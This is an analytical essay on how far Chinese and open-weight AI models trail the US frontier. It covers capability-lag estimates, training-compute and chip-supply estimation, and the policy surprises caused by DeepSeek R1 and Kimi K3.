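UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares only the hacking ability of open and closed models, regardless of their country of origin. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded novices to problems for specialists with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released 4 months before it, and V4 Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, released 5 months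 before it. On a longer simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost 7 months earlier. UK AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It thought its tests probably underestimated open models slightly, because the testers had not tried special techniques to improve the models' performance. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to estimate a general lag of 4 to 8 months.

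Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. It also estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 4 months since January 2026.

Stanford University's annual AI Index gives the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage rather than in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the index found the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes the index's conclusion that the gap had "effectively closed". China Daily also cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at about 3% in autumn 2026, and Zhang Yaqin, an AI researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who put it at two to three months.

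| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4 Pro and American models, on tests DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and American models, five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | about 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
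| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Stanford's AI Index, March 2026 | Best American and best Chinese model | 2.7% |

Epoch AI's two comparisons, of China's lag and open models' lag, overlap heavily because the best open models have recently been Chinese. When the best open model is Chinese, China's best model is at least as good, so China's lag cannot be longer than that of open models. Epoch's longer figure for China must therefore come mainly from the earlier period it covers.

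The estimated lag also depends on how an analyst counts the months. New models arrive in jumps, so an American model rarely has exactly the same score as the Chinese one. As scaling01 explains, counting back to the frontier model just above the Chinese score makes the lag look too short, and counting back to the one just below makes it look too long. The remaining option is to fit a smooth line through the scores. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek's R1 scored about 139 in January 2025. OpenAI's o1, with 143, was then about one month old, and its predecessor o1-mini, with 137, was more than four months old. A straight line between the two gives a lag of about three months.

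Epoch AI's figures for open models show a similar spread. It reports an average lag of 4 months and an average gap of 8 points. It also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take about 7 months.

Percentages are even harder to interpret, because they depend on where a scale starts. The 8-point gap on Epoch's index is only about 5% of GPT-5's score of 150, yet it equals 4 to 7 months of progress. Stanford's 2.7% figure is therefore compatible with a lag of several months, and the words "effectively closed" could mislead anyone deciding how much time the United States has to spare.

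Changes in the tests can look like changes in the models. CAISI's estimate of how far Chinese models lag behind the frontier fell from 8 months in May to about 6 in July, when it tested GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on the seven benchmarks outside cybersecurity that CAISI reported for both. The July tests left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks on which V4 Pro had done worst. That omission probably explains some of the apparent narrowing, though GLM-5.2 did score higher than V4 Pro on cybersecurity.

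The gap on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index changed even more. In August 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60, three points behind Anthropic's Opus 5. By late 2026, after Artificial Analysis had changed its method, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the leading American one. Rankings also shift when companies release new models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September.

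UK AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, using test suites that differed at least in part. Their agreement is good evidence about the released model, and a government worried about criminals downloading GLM-5.2 needs little more. But if Z.ai had kept a stronger model to itself, neither institute's tests would have revealed it.

Public sources don't settle whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that it shrank from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% in the autumn. Around the same time, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might be falling up to nine months behind, as the United States tightened controls on chips and American companies made distillation harder. A Chinese official who trusted Bloomberg's figure and an American official who trusted CAISI's could disagree about whether the United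 States was months ahead, even though both relied on public information.

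## What compute figures reveal

Test scores measure existing models. Governments also want to know what a rival could build next, and computing power is a useful clue because developers have made much of their progress by training models with more of it. Outsiders try to estimate how much compute went into particular models and how many chips a company or country has. Reliable chip estimates would help them judge even unreleased models, since a laboratory cannot train a model that needs more compute than it can get.

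### Two ways to estimate training compute

In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its public database of AI models, the organisation explains two main methods. The counting method adds up the arithmetic that the training must have required. When a model reads a token, it does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, so each parameter needs about six operations per token:

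training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula counts only active parameters because some models, including DeepSeek's V3, are mixtures of experts. In these models, most parameters belong to groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few experts.

The hardware method starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

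Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is usually only 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. OpenAI disclosed that the large version of its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. A V100 can do 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30%, which gives about 8 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI prefers the counting method when it has enough detail, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation.

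Analysts can check one method against the other if a developer publishes the details both need. If the training required more operations than the chips could have done at full speed, at least one published figure must be wrong.

### Checking DeepSeek's claims about V3

With the figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the counting method gives

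6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, and the total is about 10¹⁰ seconds. An H800 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the chips could have done about 10²⁵ operations at full speed. The training needed about a third of that, which is within the usual range.

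Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates utilisation more carefully and gets a lower figure, about 23%. It counts only the 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training, the stage in which V3 processed its 14.8 trillion tokens. It also uses a peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster than 16-bit ones.

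That is low, but mixtures of experts are hard to train efficiently. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over many chips, so each token's intermediate results had to travel to eight experts in every mixture-of-experts layer. Epoch AI calculated that sending this data one way over the network between servers could have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run, and that all the transfers together could have taken longer than the run. DeepSeek reduced the delay by computing during the transfers and placing experts that often worked together near each other. Given this design, the author thought the real puzzle was why the training had cost so much.

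A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also helps explain DeepSeek's low figure. The software developer Willison noted in *DeepSeek v3* that Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on about 15 trillion tokens, 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek. Llama is not a mixture of experts, so all 405 billion of its parameters are active, about 11 times DeepSeek's 37 billion. The number of active parameters alone can therefore account for nearly the whole difference in GPU-hours, and anyone can check that number in the published weights.

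Outsiders cannot check the token count or the GPU-hours in the same way, because DeepSeek supplied both. If the company had halved both figures in its report, the calculated utilisation would be the same. The calculation shows that DeepSeek could have trained V3 as it described, and Epoch AI saw no evidence that it had underreported its costs. But the calculation covers only the final training run, not DeepSeek's stock of chips, its earlier experiments or its total spending.

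### The dispute over the "$6 million"

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, by multiplying its GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage of V3's training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (further training to make it useful as an assistant) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
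| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek warned in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. The total also has no entry for training the R1-series model whose outputs formed part of V3's post-training data.

Many readers still took the figure as the cost of building a frontier model, and it helped set off a fall in technology shares in January 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the claim "exaggerated and a little bit misleading", according to a press report quoted by the blogger Tsai (2025).

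The most detailed rebuttal came from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips. These included about 10,000 each of the H800 and H100, and many H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them, and was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. It referred readers to its own model of the chip market for the details, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

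The low and high figures can both be right. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips as fast as the H800, those chips could supply 2.788 million GPU-hours in about 56 hours. DeepSeek reported using only 2,048 chips for pre-training, about 4% of the number Patel and colleagues estimated. The other chips could have been running experiments, serving customers or trading for the hedge fund.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, wrote that experts, whom they did not name in the text, put the "true compute costs" of V3 closer to half a billion dollars. The figure resembles SemiAnalysis's lower bound for DeepSeek's hardware spending. If it came from there, it describes equipment that DeepSeek could reuse for many models, and it is not comparable with the $5.576 million, which covers a single training run.

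Which compute figure is most useful depends on what a government wants to know. A government wondering who else could copy DeepSeek's V3 from the published method should use the compute for the final training run, because an imitator can skip most of DeepSeek's failed experiments. If it wants to know how fast DeepSeek might improve, it needs the company's total number of chips, which DeepSeek had not published.

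### The missing cost of R1

DeepSeek gave no compute figure for R1 in January 2025. Patel and colleagues thought it had left the figure out deliberately, because it would have revealed more chips than the public story suggested. Epoch AI tried to calculate it from the published method. At each step of the reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each question. Epoch's estimate for the first phase of this training was

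8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 operations ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations,

or about $1 million. The formula uses eight operations per parameter because V3's design makes generating long answers unusually expensive. The paper did not disclose the number of questions or answers per step, so Epoch borrowed both from earlier DeepSeek work and warned that this was its biggest source of uncertainty. It settled on $1 million for all of R1's additional training, and thought it about equally likely to be too high or too low.

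The actual figure appeared in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A table in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) preprint puts the extra training at 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent of $2 per GPU-hour. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone, took 101,000 of those hours, creating training examples took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. DeepSeek used 512 chips.

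If DeepSeek's figure is right, Epoch's estimate was more than three times too high. The disclosed hardware could not even have performed the number of operations Epoch calculated for the first phase, since 101,000 GPU-hours at Epoch's peak speed amount to only about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. DeepSeek most likely used fewer questions or answers per step than Epoch had assumed. An outside estimate that is off by a factor of three can still distinguish a small training run from a very large one, but it would be too rough to catch a developer that exceeded an agreed limit by, say, 50%.

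The disclosure also undermines SemiAnalysis's suspicion about why DeepSeek had left the figure out, although the disclosed figure covers only successful training runs, as the V3 figure did. Peer review added some assurance, but journal referees do not normally inspect a company's computers. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the referees' comments led DeepSeek to clarify technical details, including the kinds of data it had used.

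DeepSeek also acknowledged that it had used A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to prepare a smaller prototype. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, US officials had earlier suspected the company of holding H100s without authorisation. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the 512 H800s before the American export restrictions took effect. Foreign governments got these details about eight months after R1's release, when DeepSeek chose to publish them.

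### Closed models and leaked figures

Developers of closed models usually publish much less, so analysts have to rely on leaks. The best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-4, which was trained on about 25,000 A100 chips for roughly three months, according to a leaked account that SemiAnalysis published in 2023. An A100 can do about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at one-third utilisation the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about six times V3's total.

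Epoch AI gives each estimate in its database a 90% confidence band. "Confident" estimates should be right to within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" ones to within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" ones to within a factor of 31. Epoch uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate because the model's chips and training time come from second-hand reports. For the GPT-4 estimate of 2 × 10²⁵, the band runs from about a fifth of V3's compute to nearly 200 times as much. This band may be wider than necessary. CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training foundational models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Such a cost would be hard to reconcile with a run the size of V3's.

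Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the parameter or token counts of their recent frontier models, so outsiders cannot use the counting method to estimate the training compute of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-5.5. No well-founded public estimate for these models appears to exist. Open weights show a model's parameter count, but analysts still have to guess the number of training tokens unless the developer discloses it.

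When a model's architecture, data and hardware are all secret, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find how much compute the new model probably needed. This method overestimates compute when a developer has found a more efficient way to train. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 but did much worse on benchmarks, so an estimate for V3 based on Llama would have been too high. Because these estimates are derived from test scores, they also add little to what a government already knows from the scores, and they inherit any errors in them.

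In 2026, a leaked transcript attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, contained detailed claims about the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's AI chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compares several of these claims with technical papers, supply-chain data and company disclosures. Like the utilisation check, such a comparison can expose an impossible claim, but a plausible claim may still be false.

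### Data centres seen from above

Companies find it harder to hide the buildings where they train their models. Large AI data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible to commercial satellites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find sites through news reports and satellite images, then combine the images with building permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of a building's coolers indicate how much power it can use.

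Estimating a data centre's computing capacity from its power requires knowing which chips it contains. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, so a site with 170 megawatts for its computers could run about 133,000 H100s. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has that much power, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at only 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that compares a chip's peak speed with that of an H100. Huawei uses its own Ascend chips, which need more power for the same speed. An analyst who inferred the site's power from its coolers and assumed it used H100s would have overestimated its capacity by about 65%.

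Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but Horinger is still large compared with the published training runs. If each H100-equivalent worked as fast as DeepSeek's chips did on V3, the site could repeat V3's pre-training in about a day and a half. The images cannot show whether Huawei has ever done a training run of that size there. Companies use such sites for experiments, training and serving customers, as Epoch AI's *Data centers* explains, and the buildings at one site may not be connected to each other. A capacity estimate therefore gives an upper limit on what a developer could have trained at a site, but doesn't reveal what it trained.

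The map is also incomplete. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. It has to be updated often, because the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that rate, a year-old figure would be less than a third of the current one. Other analysts may struggle to reproduce the work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to read the images, and SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to companies.

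Unlike the analysis of released models, satellites can give early warning. A big data centre takes up to two years to build, so analysts can see new capacity coming before anyone trains a model on it.

### How many chips does China have?

Counting the chips in a whole country is even harder. Analysts start with Nvidia's legal sales to China and the output of Chinese factories, but these figures omit some of the supply, including smuggled chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The high end of that range would equal the chips at several sites the size of Horinger, while the low end would barely change the national total.

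Huawei's own production is also uncertain, because counting only the output of Chinese factories misses the dies it obtained from abroad. A die is the piece of silicon that does a chip's calculations. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, citing government sources, reported that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million dies for its Ascend chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which American export rules barred from supplying Huawei. Each Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, so they would be enough for about a million chips if none were faulty.

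Dies also need high-bandwidth memory, fast memory mounted beside the processor, and China has trouble getting enough of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, and will get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By those figures, Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have as much as Nvidia but still produce only about 11% as much computing power. Even a large error in estimates of smuggling would therefore leave the overall American lead in chip production intact.

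But a national lead in compute is weak evidence of how much a single laboratory has. Training V3 took 2,048 chips, so even the low estimate of 10,000 smuggled chips in a year could be enough for several runs of that size at once. Smuggled Nvidia chips are also more useful to developers than their speed alone suggests. Software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and Chinese developers will probably keep training on Western chips for the next few years when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

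ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to estimate the country's total compute. It includes a complaint that the US government cannot know how China is using compute without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers. Its author hoped that Washington secretly had a credible estimate of its own, which would make the public one redundant.

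## Why DeepSeek in 2025 and Kimi K3 in 2026 came as surprises

Test scores and compute estimates protect a government from surprise only if decision-makers see them in time and believe them. Twice in eighteen months, Washington reacted with alarm to a Chinese model, first DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and then Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, although Chinese laboratories had been publishing their work openly. If public information gives early and full warning, as the redundancy argument assumes, neither model should have been much of a shock.

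### What counts as a strategic surprise

The classic study of strategic surprise is the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), which examines why Japan's attack on the American fleet in December 1941 succeeded. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. In a September 1941 message, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. In hindsight, the request looks like preparation for a bombing raid, but Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships in other ports, and American officers mostly treated it as routine spying. Wohlstetter called the clues that pointed to the attack "signals" and the irrelevant or contradictory information "noise". She concluded that Washington had plenty of signals but could not pick them out of the noise.

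Her distinction is also a warning about hindsight. Someone who knows the outcome can find the clues in the record, but a reader at the time may not have been able to tell them from the rest. Much of the writing about DeepSeek's early warning signs dates from the weeks after R1's release.

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, defines a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and therefore requires a major response. The person surprised must be a decision-maker responsible for the relevant policy, so an advance can surprise a government even if researchers saw it coming. Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge that policymakers partly decide which surprises are strategic, since the definition includes their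 response.

Past intelligence failures had different causes. Sometimes the evidence was missing, because a rival had hidden it or analysts couldn't get it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence expected it to. In other cases the evidence existed but the right people never read it. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers slowed the sharing of information between intelligence agencies and the police. Sometimes people read the evidence but did not believe what it implied. American analysts noticed a communist build-up before the Tet Offensive in Vietnam in 1968, but did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday.

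An official channel is an obvious remedy only when evidence was missing. If the evidence was available but nobody read it, a government would gain more by reorganising its own offices. If officials read it and dismissed it, another report would help only if they trusted the new source more.

### What anyone could see before January 2025

DeepSeek was not a secretive company. Angelo Calvello, a consultant writing in Institutional Investor, counts more than ten papers that it published before January 2025. The main releases came in this order:

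| Date | What DeepSeek made public | Who had noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2: weights and a paper | Chinese competitors, specialist analysts and, by June, a few Western journalists |
| 20 November 2024 | A preview of R1 on its website, without weights or a paper | The technology press and some researchers |
| 26 December 2024 | V3: weights, a technical report and the $5.576 million cost figure | Software developers and AI analysts |
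| 20 January 2025 | R1: weights and a paper, with free use in its app | AI researchers at once, then millions of app users |
| 27 January 2025 | Nothing new about V3 or R1 | Investors and senior politicians |

V2 was cheap enough to force DeepSeek's far larger Chinese rivals, including ByteDance and Alibaba, into a price war, as Mok recounts in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. In June 2024 the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported the developers' claim that V2's coding version beat competitors at a fraction of the cost, despite American restrictions on chips. Investors panicked over much the same claim in January 2025.

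DeepSeek's November preview was a more specific warning. OpenAI had introduced o1-preview, a reasoning model like R1, in September 2024. About ten weeks later, DeepSeek put its own reasoning model online, claimed that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests and promised to publish the weights. It published them exactly two months after the preview. V3 came out in between, and Willison published his comparison of V3 with Meta's model almost immediately.

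American markets traded for four days after R1's release without a crash. Then, on Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, because investors feared that developers would need fewer of its chips. The cost figure behind much of that fear had been public for a month. Mok puts Nvidia's loss in market value at $589 billion. The shares rose about 9% the next day, recovering less than half of the loss.

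The audience had grown that week. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, attributes the panic to several things happening at once. DeepSeek offered a free, well-designed app that showed users the model's reasoning, which was new to most of them. It released R1 just before a series of American models, when the gap looked smallest. And many people compared the cost of V3's final training run with the entire budgets of American laboratories, despite DeepSeek's own warning.

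### Was R1 a shock or part of a trend?

In the week of the crash, many commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Others thought this an overreaction, according to *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025), a round-up of views from the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute. Yasir Atalan, who wrote the CSIS article, rejected the comparison because DeepSeek relied on American chips and because AI companies compete through repeated small advances and learn from one another. Sputnik was also the first satellite, whereas OpenAI had released a reasoning model four months before R1.

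The capability figures partly support Atalan. Every frontier model on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and R1 was about three months behind, a smaller gap than usual for Chinese models. Thezvi thought the real gap was about eight months and that R1 had matched some conspicuous abilities faster by copying what others had shown to be possible. By either estimate, China had not taken the lead. People who had assumed that export controls would keep Chinese companies far behind had more reason to be shocked than people who had been following the scores.

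Rush Doshi, another of Froman's contributors, divided commentators into two schools that disagreed about the cause of the surprise. The "downplayers" believed DeepSeek had a secret supply of advanced chips, which would mean outsiders lacked crucial evidence. The "hypers" believed it had found ways to manage with less computing power. If the hypers were right, DeepSeek had published those methods, and outsiders had not read them or had not taken them seriously.

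Some evidence was missing, including R1's training cost and DeepSeek's total number of chips, and nobody outside the company could inspect R1's weights before 20 January. But the details that DeepSeek and Nvidia gave in September 2025 have made the downplayers' explanation less necessary, though the total number of chips is still unknown.

Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the surprise on a lack of regular contact between American policymakers and the researchers who had a better picture of Chinese AI, rather than on a lack of information. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece from 2025, says one obstacle was that intelligence analysts faced onerous hurdles before they could approach American companies, because their agencies treated this as collecting foreign intelligence. The article also mentions reports that some Pentagon employees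 were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024, yet senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

The same article lists clues that seem less useful. Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek since 2023 and mentioned its ambition to build artificial general intelligence and its office of 1,950 square metres. The city of Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing power. An analyst in 2024 would have found similar ambitions and subsidies across China's technology industry. Around the time of R1's release, three other Chinese laboratories also said their new models could match or beat OpenAI's o1. In Wohlstetter's terms, most of this was noise, while the papers, the open weights and the November preview were signals that a specialist could check.

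American AI companies and technology investors are less likely to have missed the papers, since reading competitors' research is part of their job. Calvello argues that they wrongly assumed the American lead was insurmountable and that raising the most money would protect a company from competition. They also overestimated how much the chip restrictions would hold China back, in his view. Langan Riekhof and Lin similarly argue that China watchers did not consider that engineers might write software to get more out of inferior chips. Engineers had known this technique for decades but neglected it while hardware kept getting faster.

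Accounts differ on how surprised the experts were. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that R1 did not shock most AI researchers, but Froman writes that DeepSeek's app stunned many researchers, and The Cipher Brief says the same of many leading developers. Both may be true of some people, who could have known that DeepSeek was good without expecting it to match o1 so soon. The evidence is mostly later recollection and commentary, but it suggests that senior officials were surprised mainly because warnings had not reached them, while companies and investors had seen enough to be better prepared but did not believe what it implied.

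R1 was less clearly a strategic surprise than the Hoover essay suggests, because the essay's definition requires a major response and Mok calls the American political response "rather subdued". President Trump described DeepSeek as a wake-up call for American industry but also a positive development, since it might make AI cheaper. The response was easier to see in Beijing. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Singer and Sheehan (2025), dates a new era in Chinese AI policy from DeepSeek's success. China's leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level Communist Party meetings, urged local governments to use AI in critical infrastructure and promised new laws.

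### Would a channel to Beijing have helped in 2024?

American and Chinese officials began to open a channel on 14 May 2024, when they met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI, about a week after DeepSeek released V2. They discussed AI risks and governance, and China also complained about American restrictions. Even if the two sides had met every month after that to tell each other about important advances, the Chinese officials could have warned the Americans only of what they themselves knew.

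China's leaders probably did not know that R1 would be a success. Singer and Sheehan describe them as "seemingly surprised by their developers' success", but this is an inference about their state of mind, and leaders may publicly embrace a success that officials had privately expected. Mok also thinks it unlikely that the state planned DeepSeek's rise. Atalan suspects that the government orchestrated the cluster of Chinese releases in January 2025, though the approach of Lunar New Year could explain the timing just as well. If Atalan is right, some officials knew the release dates in advance, but perhaps not how well the models would do.

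The Chinese state had some contact with DeepSeek. Companies must pass a security review that covers political content before they offer a chatbot to the public. Officials could have known what DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss without knowing how it compared with o1. The leadership had noticed the company by 20 January 2025, when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out. A message sent to Washington that day would have given no advance warning, because DeepSeek published R1's weights the same day.

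DeepSeek's own staff did know, and in November they announced what they were working on. A notice passed from the company to a ministry and then to a foreign government would have arrived later than the announcement on the company's website. More American officials might have read the notice, because governments pay attention to messages from each other, but Washington could have got the same benefit by asking an American researcher to brief the right people.

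A declaration of DeepSeek's chips could have given analysts new evidence of how small a part of the company's spending the $5.576 million was. But neither the company nor Beijing would have wanted to list any chips that American rules barred DeepSeek from buying. The declaration also would not have calmed investors unless the governments had published it, and investors had already overlooked the warning in the V3 report.

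So an official channel in 2024 would probably not have prevented the surprise. This conclusion does not extend to every Chinese project. DeepSeek was a private company that published its work and attracted little attention from China's leaders, whereas Beijing would know about advances in a secret state programme that were hidden from the public.

### The first reaction to Kimi K3

By the summer of 2026 the American government was much better prepared. CAISI had been testing Chinese models, including an earlier one from Moonshot, for almost a year, and had published its latest estimate of how far they lagged days before Kimi K3 came out. The Siasat Daily's *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action* had also reported before the release that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had warned Congress that China was quickly narrowing the gap.

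Moonshot released Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". It said that policymakers had taken comfort from estimates that China lagged by six to twelve months, including CAISI's estimate of eight, but argued that the American lead might have collapsed far faster than expected. By Friday, David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, had called the release "concerning", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a congressional investigation, The Next Web reported, while the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy.

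Liu (2026) reports in *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity to meet demand and had to suspend new subscriptions within two days. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* compared the resulting fall in technology shares with the DeepSeek shock, but this fall was much milder. Nvidia dropped a little over 2% on the day of the release and Google dropped 4.4%, according to thezvi.

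Much of the excitement came from Arena, a website where people compare the work of two models and choose the one they prefer. Its ranking for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites, put Kimi K3 first with 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618, according to The Decoder. No Chinese model had led that ranking before. On a scale of this kind, where 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, the expected share of comparisons that Kimi K3 wins against Fable 5 is

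1 / (1 + 10^(−48/400)) ≈ 57%.

So people would have preferred its web pages to Fable's somewhat more than half the time. That is notable for a cheaper, open-weight model, but the result covers one popular skill and depends on visitors' taste.

### What further tests showed

Moonshot had been more cautious than the headlines. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes the company as saying that Kimi K3 had a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's list of 35 tests looked impressive, but scaling01 noticed that 24 of them measured either vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in several steps. None covered hacking or the use of long documents. The joint British and American tests, published a week after the release, found Kimi K3 far behind in hacking. It also did badly on Tier 4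 of FrontierMath, a set of problems that challenge professional mathematicians, getting about 39% right while some American models got close to 90%.

Other results confirmed that the model was good. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) placed it second to Fable 5 on a test of office work that uses private documents, so Moonshot could not have trained on the questions. But Kimi K3 cost more to run on these tasks than Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, and averaged nearly an hour per task. In *Import AI 465* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, saw signs that Moonshot had tuned the model to popular benchmarks at the expense of other abilities.

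Estimates of Kimi K3's overall lag depended on the index. The blogger scaling01 calculated from Artificial Analysis's index that it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, but more than half of that index was agentic and short coding tasks, which suited Kimi K3. Using Epoch AI's method and preliminary scores, scaling01 got 4.4 to 5.3 months, or about 6 months when comparing the two countries' long-run trends. Thezvi also guessed six months. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute disagreed with all such figures and wrote that China had caught up.

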